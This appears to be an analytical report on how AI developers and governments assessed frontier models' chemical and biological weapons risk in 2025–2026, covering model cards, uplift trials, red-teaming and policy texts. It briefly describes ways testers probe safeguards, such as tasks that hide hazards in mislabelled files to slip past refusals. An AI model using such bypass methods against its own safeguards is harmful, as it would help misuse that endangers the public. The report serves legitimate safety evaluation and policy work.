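xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, gives miss rates for the input filter. It let through 3 percent of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry ones, though it missed more when testers tried to get around it. An ordinary miss rate of 3 percent is inside the limit, but 20 independent attempts at that rate would still succeed about 46 percent of the time.

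Publishing these figures partly answered an earlier criticism. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on the models of mid-2025, criticized xAI for not explaining what its filters were or how well they worked, and called its claims about refusals dubious. Its title describes a change across the industry. Once a company stops arguing that its model lacks dangerous knowledge, its case for release depends on the safeguards, and knowledge tests have much less effect on the decision.

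On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a new version of the framework to comply with a California law. It kept the named question sets, the 1-in-20 rule and a promise to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. The description of BioLP-bench now had a footnote about WMDP and a page number in the middle of a sentence, evidently left over from copying the August text. This is a small piece of evidence that a test can stay in a company's rules because someone reused a paragraph, without anybody deciding that it was still the best measure available.

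### Grok 4.6 and the missing thresholds

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports six sets of scores on biological and chemical ability, all from public multiple-choice tests. It also lists human scores for WMDP, which the original paper lacked: 61 percent in biology and 43 percent in chemistry, against 91 and 90 percent for the model. xAI cautioned that specialists working on familiar material would probably do better than these human scores suggest.

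The card contains a mistake that matters for judging risk. According to its text, the model did worse than humans on Cloning Scenarios, but its table lists the model at 67 percent and humans at 60. xAI again responded to the results with input filters. Outside evaluators red-teamed an early version, but xAI asked them to probe its refusals, which is different from having biologists test what the model can do without safeguards.

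The framework changed much more in the version that took effect on 30 June. xAI (2026) dropped the 1-in-20 rule, set no other numerical limit and named no biological or chemical test. It listed question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies among the methods it may use. It said it would consider expert red-teaming when deciding whether a model had reached a threshold, and would base the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. On paper, this is close to Anthropic's approach. xAI referred to "risk tiers" for each kind of danger but did not list them.

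SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) six weeks later. The model scored 90.0 percent on WMDP biology and 67.4 percent on the VCT with its production safeguards off. SpaceXAI nevertheless placed it "below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". The card cites the June version of the framework (FAIF) for these thresholds, but neither document gives one for biological or chemical knowledge, so readers cannot check the claim.

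None of xAI's earlier numbers applies to the new claim, which is about what the model knows. The 2025 limits of 65 percent on WMDP biology and 15 percent on the VCT were for models with safeguards on, so Grok 4.6's scores without safeguards do not show that it broke them. By the formula above, it would have met both limits if its safeguards had made it refuse about 28 percent of the WMDP biology questions and 78 percent of the VCT questions. The 1-in-20 rule was about answering restricted requests rather than knowledge.

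| Test, without safeguards | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 87% | 91% | 90.0% |
| WMDP chemistry | 83% | 90% | 85.3% |
| VCT | 60% (text only) | 54% | 67.4% |

WMDP scores no longer distinguished xAI's models. Grok 4.6 scored 0.9 points lower than Grok 4.5 in biology and 2.0 points lower in chemistry, both within the margin of error. The VCT was still more informative, though comparing its scores can be misleading. xAI's April card gives Grok 4 a VCT score of 55 percent, whereas Grok 4's own card gives 60 percent for one version and 71 percent for another. The use of picture questions may explain part of the difference.

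SpaceXAI took the scores to indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", a surprising reading of a VCT score three times the expert average. None of the tests in the card's biology section compares people working with and without the model, so they could not have measured uplift. The wording also leaves out novices, who are the main concern in most companies' rules. SpaceXAI may be right that the model adds little, since the Active Site trial found that high scores did not turn into laboratory success for beginners, but supporting that claim requires evidence from people using the model.

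Refusal scores depend on the choice of questions as much as knowledge scores do. Grok 4.6 caught 100 percent of the dangerous biology and chemistry requests in SpaceXAI's own sets. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports results from a harder test by an outside tester, LatchBio, which wrote 46 tasks that look like ordinary research and hide the hazard in data or mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of them and completed 64.8 percent of the routine tasks, and no other model scored above 50 percent on both.

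SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (September 2026) bases its case for the model's safety entirely on refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. It gives no WMDP or VCT score. It reports a combined score of 62.4 percent on LatchBio's test, almost the same as Grok 4.6's average of 62.1 percent, although SpaceXAI had built what it called an entirely new set of safeguards. The emphasis had moved away from questions that test knowledge, but the replacement was still a fixed list of prompts that yields a percentage.

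### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic rewrote its risk policy in February 2026 and published its first system card under the new version in April, for Claude Mythos Preview. Under the old policy, which led to the precautionary ASL-3 decision of 2025, Anthropic sorted test results by whether they could rule a danger in or out. It now presents its evidence and gives an overall judgement. When it published the card, Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview generally, and it wrote that its assessment would also inform decisions about continued training.

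Anthropic assesses its models for two levels of ability. A model at the first level, CB-1, can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A model at the second, CB-2, can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

For CB-1, Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way. The model could give specific information that might save even experts substantial time, so the company applied strong filters and controlled who could get exemptions, which made the exact answer less important. Most of the dispute over WMDP, the VCT and the Active Site trial concerns how much models help novices, and by April 2026 Anthropic was willing to put safeguards on its strongest model without settling that question.

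The harder decision was about new weapons. Anthropic used three kinds of evidence:

- Specialists red-teamed the model and compared its abilities with those of other sources and of experts of differing quality.
- Biology PhD graduates constructed the same catastrophic scenarios as the specialists had used, and assessors judged whether their plans were feasible.
- The model did a biological design and prediction task that leading people in the American labour market had also done.

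The specialists found the model very good at combining published knowledge, including from different fields, but weaker at problems that needed a new approach. It tended to overcomplicate plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. No participant in the planning trial produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model working alone with software tools. Experts consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. However, Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts on both parts of the design task.

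Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, because of its limits in open-ended reasoning and strategic judgement. Anthropic was less sure how much the model might speed up groups that already had expertise. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic took the experts' success as a sign that the model multiplies people's existing abilities. A trial in which PhD graduates fail is therefore more reassuring about PhD graduates than about a team whose members can recognise and repair the model's mistakes.

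The conclusion also depends on how one reads the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the relevant groups "significant help" by making them more productive. It took the threshold to mean a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. This stricter reading is reasonable, since the literal one would cover any good search engine. But Anthropic explained it in the same document as the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose that reading before or after seeing them.

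The chemical risk assessment drew on much less evidence than the biological one. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons red-teamed the model, and their impressions resembled those of the biologists. Anthropic had run no chemical tests of its own for Claude Opus 4, so this was more than it had done before, but two people can easily miss the same things.

### What the automated tests were still for

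Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview saturated many of its most concrete and objectively scored evaluations. Anthropic still ran automated tests of knowledge and skill. The model did well on all the tests about known biological weapons except one on suppliers' screening, where two older Claude models did better. Anthropic warned that its conclusions "increasingly rely on subjective judgments".

Automated tests also helped Anthropic apply the results of slower tests to its finished model. Red-teaming and uplift trials take so long that the company ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model, saved during training, with its safeguards removed. It then compared the snapshots on automated tests, which gave it confidence that their dangerous abilities were similar.

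Saturation also weakens this argument, because two snapshots can both score near the maximum on a test even if one is considerably better at the work that matters. Comparisons on harder tasks, such as the biological design one, are more convincing. A company that drops automated tests because they no longer settle the main question may therefore also have trouble connecting its human trials to the model it releases.

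Anthropic concluded that the later model Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capability beyond Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remained low with the safeguards in place. If the assessment of Mythos Preview was right, Anthropic can apply it to a weaker model without a full new set of trials, but any error in it would affect every model cleared by comparison.

### The complaint about too few experts

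Critics could object that xAI relied too heavily on public question sets. Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 had nearly the opposite complaint. They agreed the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but thought the conclusion depended far too much on slow, subjective work by a few specialists. By their reading, fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

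The reviewers wanted more experts and more automation. Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May, and the reviewers feared that human evaluation would become too slow as models improved. They also questioned whether an existing test, a biological design task, measured the model's full ability. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to report how the score changed when the model was given more.

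The reviewers were also concerned about independence. Anthropic had given outside assessors a near-final version of the model to check for risks such as loss of control, but it reported no such check for chemical and biological risk, where much depended on judgement. The reviewers suggested letting an outside body see all the private evidence, question the company and publish its conclusions. This would be better than publishing the evidence itself, because details of how experts tried to plan an attack are especially important to keep secret.

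Simple arithmetic supports the worry about numbers. Suppose that n people try to produce a sound plan with a model's help and none succeeds. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of ten people produces a sound plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. With thirty people it could be about 10 percent, and with a hundred about 3 percent. A good red-teaming exercise can teach more than these figures suggest, because specialists learn more from each plan than whether it passes. But finding no sound plans in a small group doesn't rule out a success rate that most people would find alarming.

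More automated tests would still require judgement. Someone has to decide whether a new test resembles the difficult part of making a weapon, and experts would have to write and mark it. Automation would let a company run the same tasks on every snapshot, give the model more time or better tools, and then send the surprising results to its specialists. The reviewers' demand is therefore compatible with the criticism of WMDP, which was mostly about using a quiz on published facts rather than about automatic grading itself.

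### The case for intermediate warning levels

Anthropic and xAI would be easier to hold to account if they published warning levels below the point where they consider a model too dangerous. Anthropic's two thresholds are so far apart that a model can go from saving a specialist some time to nearly replacing the specialist and still be rated "not CB-2". xAI has not published its thresholds, which gives outsiders even less warning.

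An intermediate level would require early action when a result is worrying but not decisive. For example, a company could commit in advance to bring in outside reviewers if any PhD graduate in a planning trial produced a plan without critical flaws, and to restrict access and begin a larger trial if one in ten did. These figures are only illustrations, but fixing such figures before the results arrive makes it harder to reinterpret a threshold when a model approaches it.

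Acting early is valuable because preparations take time. Nearly eight months passed between the first session of the Active Site trial and the publication of its results, far longer than a company usually has between training a model and releasing it. Anthropic could protect Claude Opus 4 promptly in 2025 because it had started work on the safeguards early. OpenAI's description of its older models as "on the cusp" of High capability served a similar purpose, although OpenAI named no level in advance.

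Warning levels have drawbacks. They need a measure with several steps between safe and dangerous, and question sets are the cheapest way to get one, so companies might go back to relying on scores. The 2024 rule for Claude 3 took this form, with a 25 percent gain on a private question set leading to expert review. A model may also improve fast enough to skip a level. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's general gains were above its previous trend. Warning levels would work best if they combined a quick automated trigger with a result from human testing that the company must obtain before relaxing its precautions.

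### Where the other companies stand

Other companies' reports from 2025 and 2026 fall between these two cases. OpenAI reported activating its biological and chemical safeguards for *ChatGPT agent* without definitive proof that they were necessary. According to the commentary on load-bearing safeguards, Google DeepMind also took this approach, but its report contained almost no information about what the safeguards were. The table lists the main tests and the main reason for the decision in each case. The rows for 2025 describe older models than those the companies now offer.

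| Company and model | Main tests reported | What the decision rested on |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Public and private question sets, refusal tests | Scores below thresholds that it did not print |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Automated tests, red-teaming, uplift trials | For new weapons, red-teaming and trials with PhD graduates |
| Meta, Code World Model (2026) | BioLP-bench | No better than similar models already available |
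| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Four question sets, outside specialists | Precaution, because earlier models were close to the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, models of mid-2025 | Mostly benchmarks | Possible danger, with safeguards in response |
| Amazon, Nova Premier (July 2025) | WMDP, ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench, expert review | Abilities short of its own threshold |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek (June 2025) | None that Ho and Berg could find | No published reason |

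Some of the disagreement comes from what each company compares its model with. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, and OpenAI against those of 2021. Meta compared its model with others that anyone could already download, and Reflection did the same with Kimi K3. A model no better than its rivals can show a large uplift over the older tools and none over models that are already available. Both comparisons are useful, because the first measures how much danger AI has added in total and the second measures how much a single release would add. But if every company uses the second, they can all release slightly better models in turn without any of them being responsible for the total increase in danger.

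The way each company assesses risk also seems to reflect how it started. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023, and experts still decide its hardest cases. xAI's first published plan relied on a list of public benchmarks, and its cards for Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 all report WMDP and VCT scores. This looks like path dependence inside each company, but not quite the kind Arthur described, in which each user's choice makes the same choice more attractive to others. Differences in staff, money and beliefs about the risk could equally explain why the two companies still differ. If early question sets had locked in the whole industry, companies' decisions should have grown more alike, but their published reasons grew further apart between 2025 and 2026.

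## What laws, codes and government testers ask for, 2023 to 2026

Companies could assess risk in such different ways partly because no law told them which test to use. Governments have nevertheless written a lot about AI and weapons since 2023. If early question sets locked policy into a narrow view of the risk, we would expect these official texts to name particular sets, or to treat a model's ability to answer questions as the danger itself.

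### An order that came before WMDP

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, four months before WMDP came out. The order covered models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers of the largest models had to give the government their red-team results. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, those reports had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The order did not specify a question set or require trials with human participants.

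CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a guide from a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes two studies that Biden's executive order on AI called for. The Department of Homeland Security had to consult experts, identify which types of model posed the biggest risks, and recommend oversight, including any safety tests that regulators might require. The Department of Defense had to ask the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for the second study.

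US policy therefore defined the danger as AI helping a person with a task, and relied on red-teaming for evidence, before anyone had published a question set on weapons. This fits poorly with the lock-in claim, because policymakers did not start with a question set. But President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before it was clear how officials would apply it.

### Guidance that ranks laboratory work highest

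That same month, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The guidelines are voluntary and include a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

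The appendix describes automated benchmarks, expert assessments and uplift studies. It adds a fourth type of test, the assistant task, in which a model has to give usable guidance on a specific job, such as writing a protocol. The U.S. AI Safety Institute thought the most reliable evidence "typically" came from laboratory work that closely matched the real task, though such work was expensive and hard to do safely. It thought tests simpler than the real task were often of limited use, because leading models already matched human experts on them.

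Question-answering tests still have a role in this scheme. If laboratory studies have shown how much model A helps people with a dangerous task, a developer could argue that model B is a manageable risk because it scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A small company could use this comparison instead of running its own trial, but it only works for models weaker than A. The largest public laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and the leading models of 2026 outscore them, so developers cannot use that trial to argue that a new frontier model is a manageable risk.

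The draft gives MMLU and GPQA, two general tests of academic knowledge, as examples of public benchmarks, and cites LAB-Bench in the notes. It does not cite WMDP, which had been public for ten months. The institute also warned that an inexpensive early benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. The Active Site trial found much the same thing a year later. The institute advised companies to err on the side of caution when results conflict.

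### Standards for the tests that are easiest to standardise

NIST's next relevant draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), was much narrower. It gave guidance to people who run automated tests on language models and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. NIST acknowledged that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but said they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It expected to write voluntary guidelines on other types of evaluation later.

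An international network of government AI institutes set similar limits on its guidance that July. Its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes red-teaming, even when it can be automated, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. It also leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results, which is what the dispute over WMDP was mostly about.

Both documents are about AI testing in general, so they are weak evidence about weapons policy. But they show how a test format can gain an advantage without anyone judging it the best. Automated tests are the easiest to describe in a standard, so they are standardized early. A laboratory that follows the standard can then defend its results more easily than one that invents its own red-teaming exercise. If guidance on red-teaming and human trials follows soon, the advantage will be brief.

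### What the European code allows

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI*, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet this duty. Every signatory must analyse a list of risks that includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

The code's examples of suitable methods include "Q&A sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming", human uplift studies, simulations and proxy tests for classified material. The list uses "and/or", so a company need not use every method, but those it chooses must suit the risk. They must also include open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour that nobody thought to write a question about, so running only WMDP would not be enough.

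Other conditions also push signatories beyond quizzes:

- Their tests must be valid outside the test setting as well as inside it, and other people must be able to reproduce them.
- Testing teams must include people with relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. Having designed a widely used test also counts.
- Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the company searches early and cannot find any, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one.

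That last exception gives benchmark scores their most formal role in any of these texts. A model qualifies under three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than those of a safe reference model, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And there must be no other known reason to expect a material increase in risk. The company can then skip outside evaluation before release and need not publish a summary of its risk report.

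Saturated benchmarks could let too many models qualify for the exception. Grok 4.6 scored slightly lower than Grok 4.20 on WMDP biology and chemistry, so it would look no more capable on those two tests alone, but it scored 13 points higher on the VCT. A company that applied the rule properly would notice the difference, because the code requires benchmarks that are at least "state-of-the-art" and a higher score on any relevant one can disqualify a model. However, the company first chooses the benchmarks itself, and it has a reason to prefer those on which its new model does not improve.

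A reference model need not have gone through the code's full assessment if it was on the market before the code came out, the company knows enough about it, and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore use a low benchmark score to link a new model to an old one that nobody had tested in depth.

The code also requires companies to define levels of risk in terms of "measurable" abilities. This favours numerical evidence, but not only scores on question-and-answer tests. The share of novices who complete a laboratory task also qualifies.

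### Federal plans and state laws

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in the same month as the European code. The plan has sections on evaluating national security risks in frontier models and on biosecurity. The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that CAISI leads the evaluations in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in biological risks. The plan sets no passing score and leaves the choice of method to CAISI and its partners.

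Federal attention then moved towards hacking. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that an order signed by the president on 2 June 2026 invites companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, and directs agencies to develop benchmarks for cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to Executive Order 14409, describes federal policy as still based largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, and the order as focused mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

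The order does not mention biology quizzes, but its 30-day window limits the choice of test. The laboratory stage of the Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, nearly twice as long. Government testers who first see a model a month before release can run question sets, agent tasks and red-teaming, but a comparable laboratory trial would have to wait until after release. The European code gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most tests and sets no upper limit.

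California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, leaves more to the companies. Its main clause on testing, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Intermediate warning levels are therefore optional. The company also decides which ability each threshold describes, which test measures it and what result counts as crossing it. One developer could use a VCT score and another a panel of virologists, and both could comply.

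The law turns a company's own choice of test into a duty, because the company must follow the framework it publishes. In principle, that could lock in a poor test, but xAI's experience suggests that the lock-in is weak. The framework xAI issued in December 2025 to comply with the California law still named WMDP and the VCT, and six months later xAI had removed them. A company that makes a material change need only publish the new version and justify it.

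Similarly, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe in detail how they test for critical harm, including harm from chemical and biological weapons, but specified no test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence for governments but makes no rules. It warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. The table compares the report with the texts that deal directly with weapons risk.

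| Text | Does it name a question set? | Choice of methods | Experts and human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | No | Red-teaming | Experts advise; no human trial required |
| NIST misuse draft, 2025 | General academic sets, as examples | Four types of test | Recommends both, voluntarily |
| EU code, 2025 | No | Any suitable mix, with open-ended testing | Expertise required; human trials optional |
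| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | No | CAISI and its partners choose | Agencies with biological expertise take part |
| California and New York laws, 2025 | No | The company chooses | No particular trial required |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Cites scores but prescribes no test | Reviews several | Makes no requirements |

### Tests behind closed doors

The British and American institutes are the government bodies best placed to look beyond published scores, because companies give them early access and they can work with secret information. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, developers understand their models, while government agencies know more about real attackers, past incidents and likely scenarios. Officials can supply a realistic attacker profile without publishing it.

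Government testers often use question-answering tests. In May 2024 the UK institute reported that it had asked leading models more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, and that some models did about as well as people with doctorates. Later that year the American institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. In joint pilot studies, the two institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could write code and use biology software. A score obtained without those tools is therefore best read as a minimum.

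The UK institute also does much more than ask models questions. Its studies of novices, some of them in a laboratory, and its tests of how well models write protocols come closer to the physical task than anything in most companies' reports. It has published selected findings but not the full tasks, so outsiders can learn that a model helped but can't check how hard the tasks were. Much less is public about CAISI's biological testing. A voluntary partnership gives outsiders no right to see the results, and too little US information has been made public since 2025 to show whether CAISI relies mainly on questions.

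These closed tests weaken the lock-in claim for Britain, where the officials closest to the issue paid for evidence that was slow and expensive to gather while question sets were spreading. They also show that a test's secrecy is separate from its format, since the 600 questions of 2024 were closed to the public but had the same basic limits as an open quiz.

### What a quiz leaves out

Question sets leave out large parts of the risk, but official texts cover several of them by other means. For chemistry, the rules are broader than the evidence. The European code, the California law and the NIST draft all include chemical weapons, but this does little if few people build or run the tests. The NIST appendix covers both biology and chemistry, but its examples of suitable experts are virologists, molecular biologists and biodefence specialists, with no chemists. The two uplift studies it cites,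 from OpenAI and RAND, were about biology. Companies have the same imbalance, as Anthropic's two chemical red-teamers in 2026 showed.

Materials and facilities get more attention. The NIST draft lists equipment, money, time, staff and suppliers' screening among the barriers an attacker faces, and suggests that AI companies work with firms that make DNA to order. The Action Plan supports screening those orders, which could stop an attacker regardless of what a chatbot had told them. The Frontier Model Forum cautioned that information alone may not overcome the lack of a laboratory or dangerous materials, so it wanted its novice threshold to serve mainly as a trigger for further assessment or safeguards.

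Specialised biological design tools, such as programs that design proteins, are the clearest gap. The NIST draft excludes them, the European code applies to general-purpose models, and the Center for Health Security stresses that they pose different risks from language models. The 2023 order covered some of them by setting a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at a thousandth of the computing power threshold for other models. That rule ended when President Trump rescinded the order. WMDP probably did little to cause this neglect, since a quiz for chatbots would not suit these tools.

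| Outside a typical quiz | How policy deals with it | What is still weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | In the scope of most rules | Few tests and few specialists |
| Materials and facilities | DNA screening, supplier checks, threat analysis | Linking these barriers to a model's abilities |
| Biological design tools | A reporting rule in the rescinded 2023 order | Mostly outside guidance for language models |
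| Models acting as agents | Tests with tools, in the EU code and NIST draft | Standards for long tasks and laboratory equipment |

The code and the NIST appendix cover agents better. The code lists autonomous work, tool use and control of physical systems among possible sources of risk. It requires companies to test a model with the kinds of tools its users will have, and to be as skilled as a relevant attacker at getting the most out of it. The NIST appendix includes tasks in which a model operates biology software or sends work to an automated laboratory with little human input, abilities that a multiple-choice test would measure poorly.

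### Tests built from the stages of an attack

Some researchers have tried to fix the question set. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) began the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark with *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. Most of them worked for Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that had reviewed Amazon's Nova Premier. They called WMDP the most directly applicable earlier work and made three criticisms of the existing question sets.

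Their main complaint was that large collections of separate questions hide how the answers fit together. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, five for each of 20 tasks, and a model gets 25 right. If the correct answers are scattered at random, the model will almost certainly not have all five answers for any task. If they are grouped by task, it could have everything needed for five tasks. The score is 25 percent in both cases, but the danger is very different. Many questions may also depend on one underlying skill, so a small improvement in that skill can raise the score a lot.

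Ackerman and colleagues also thought WMDP covered unskilled attackers too little. They considered such people more likely than experts to attempt an attack and more likely to gain from a model's help. Their questions would be simple, and often the same ones a student would ask, which makes misuse harder to recognise. Finally, existing question sets had too little on matters that are not strictly biological, such as planning and avoiding detection. They also had too little on the possibility that a helpful model makes someone confident enough to try.

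Their alternative divides a bacterial threat into broad categories of activity, then into elements, tasks, the questions an attacker would need answered, and the exact prompts to give a model. Each prompt belongs to one task, so a tester can see which tasks a model helps with most, and a developer can put safeguards there. The designers also looked for prompts that an ordinary web search could not answer, because a model that repeats public information adds little danger.

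This improves the content and meets Peppin and colleagues' demand that researchers study every step, but the format has changed less. A tester still enters prompts and grades the responses. The designers kept this format so that companies would find the test convenient. The test also covers only bacteria, and even a perfect result would show only that a model can supply the information for each stage, not that a person could carry the stages out.

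Brent and McKelvey (2025) made a similar proposal in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, but were more alarmed. They wanted benchmarks that follow the structure of a technical project and test whether a model can guide someone through each element needed for success. They thought existing assessments gave false comfort by relying on weak benchmarks and on the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop amateurs.

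Brent and McKelvey studied the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a virus and judged the models' guidance accurate. From this evidence, they concluded that models could already guide motivated people towards biological weapons.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn laboratory work alone. It doesn't show how often amateurs succeed, because those who fail are rarely studied. It also involved making an explosive, which differs from growing a virus. Brent and McKelvey did not have novices follow the models' advice in a laboratory. Novices did use newer models in the Active Site trial, and its results, published in February 2026, gave little support to the idea that good guidance is enough. But the trial lasted eight weeks, and a motivated attacker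 might persist for years. Brent and McKelvey's proposal for better tests is sound even if their conclusion about current danger goes too far. They thought that better benchmarks might not be enough and that broader measures might still be necessary.

### Rules that name a test and officials who read the scores

Published question sets could shape policy if legislators and regulators wrote them into the rules or judged the danger from headlines about the scores.

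There is very little evidence that governments have written the tests into the rules. None of the laws or codes names WMDP or the VCT, and the NIST draft mentions other question sets only as examples. Most of the texts describe the danger as help with making or using a weapon. The European code's exception for similar models gives benchmarks some legal weight, but it names no test and adds two other conditions. A company can therefore drop a question set that is no longer useful without waiting for a law to change. The METR comparison found a similar pattern in company policies. Those of xAI and Magic, a coding company, put heavy emphasis on numerical benchmarks, but most of the other ten did not.

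The influence of headlines is harder to rule out. The International AI Safety Report repeated the finding that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists, which is easier to remember than a long account of red-teaming. State legislators are especially likely to depend on public results because they have no access to the closed tests that national officials can run. If they see mostly published scores, they may worry much more about chatbots that answer virology questions than about chemistry or protein-design software.

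Officials can respond to a high published score with scepticism and ask for harder evidence. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cited results from OpenAI's o1 and from its own tests with the UK institute to argue that tests simpler than the real task had become less useful. Nobody has yet shown the opposite effect using records of what legislators read, such as briefing papers or drafts of a bill from before and after a well-known result. It remains a reasonable suspicion, but the prominence of the scores supports it better than any decision known to have depended on them.
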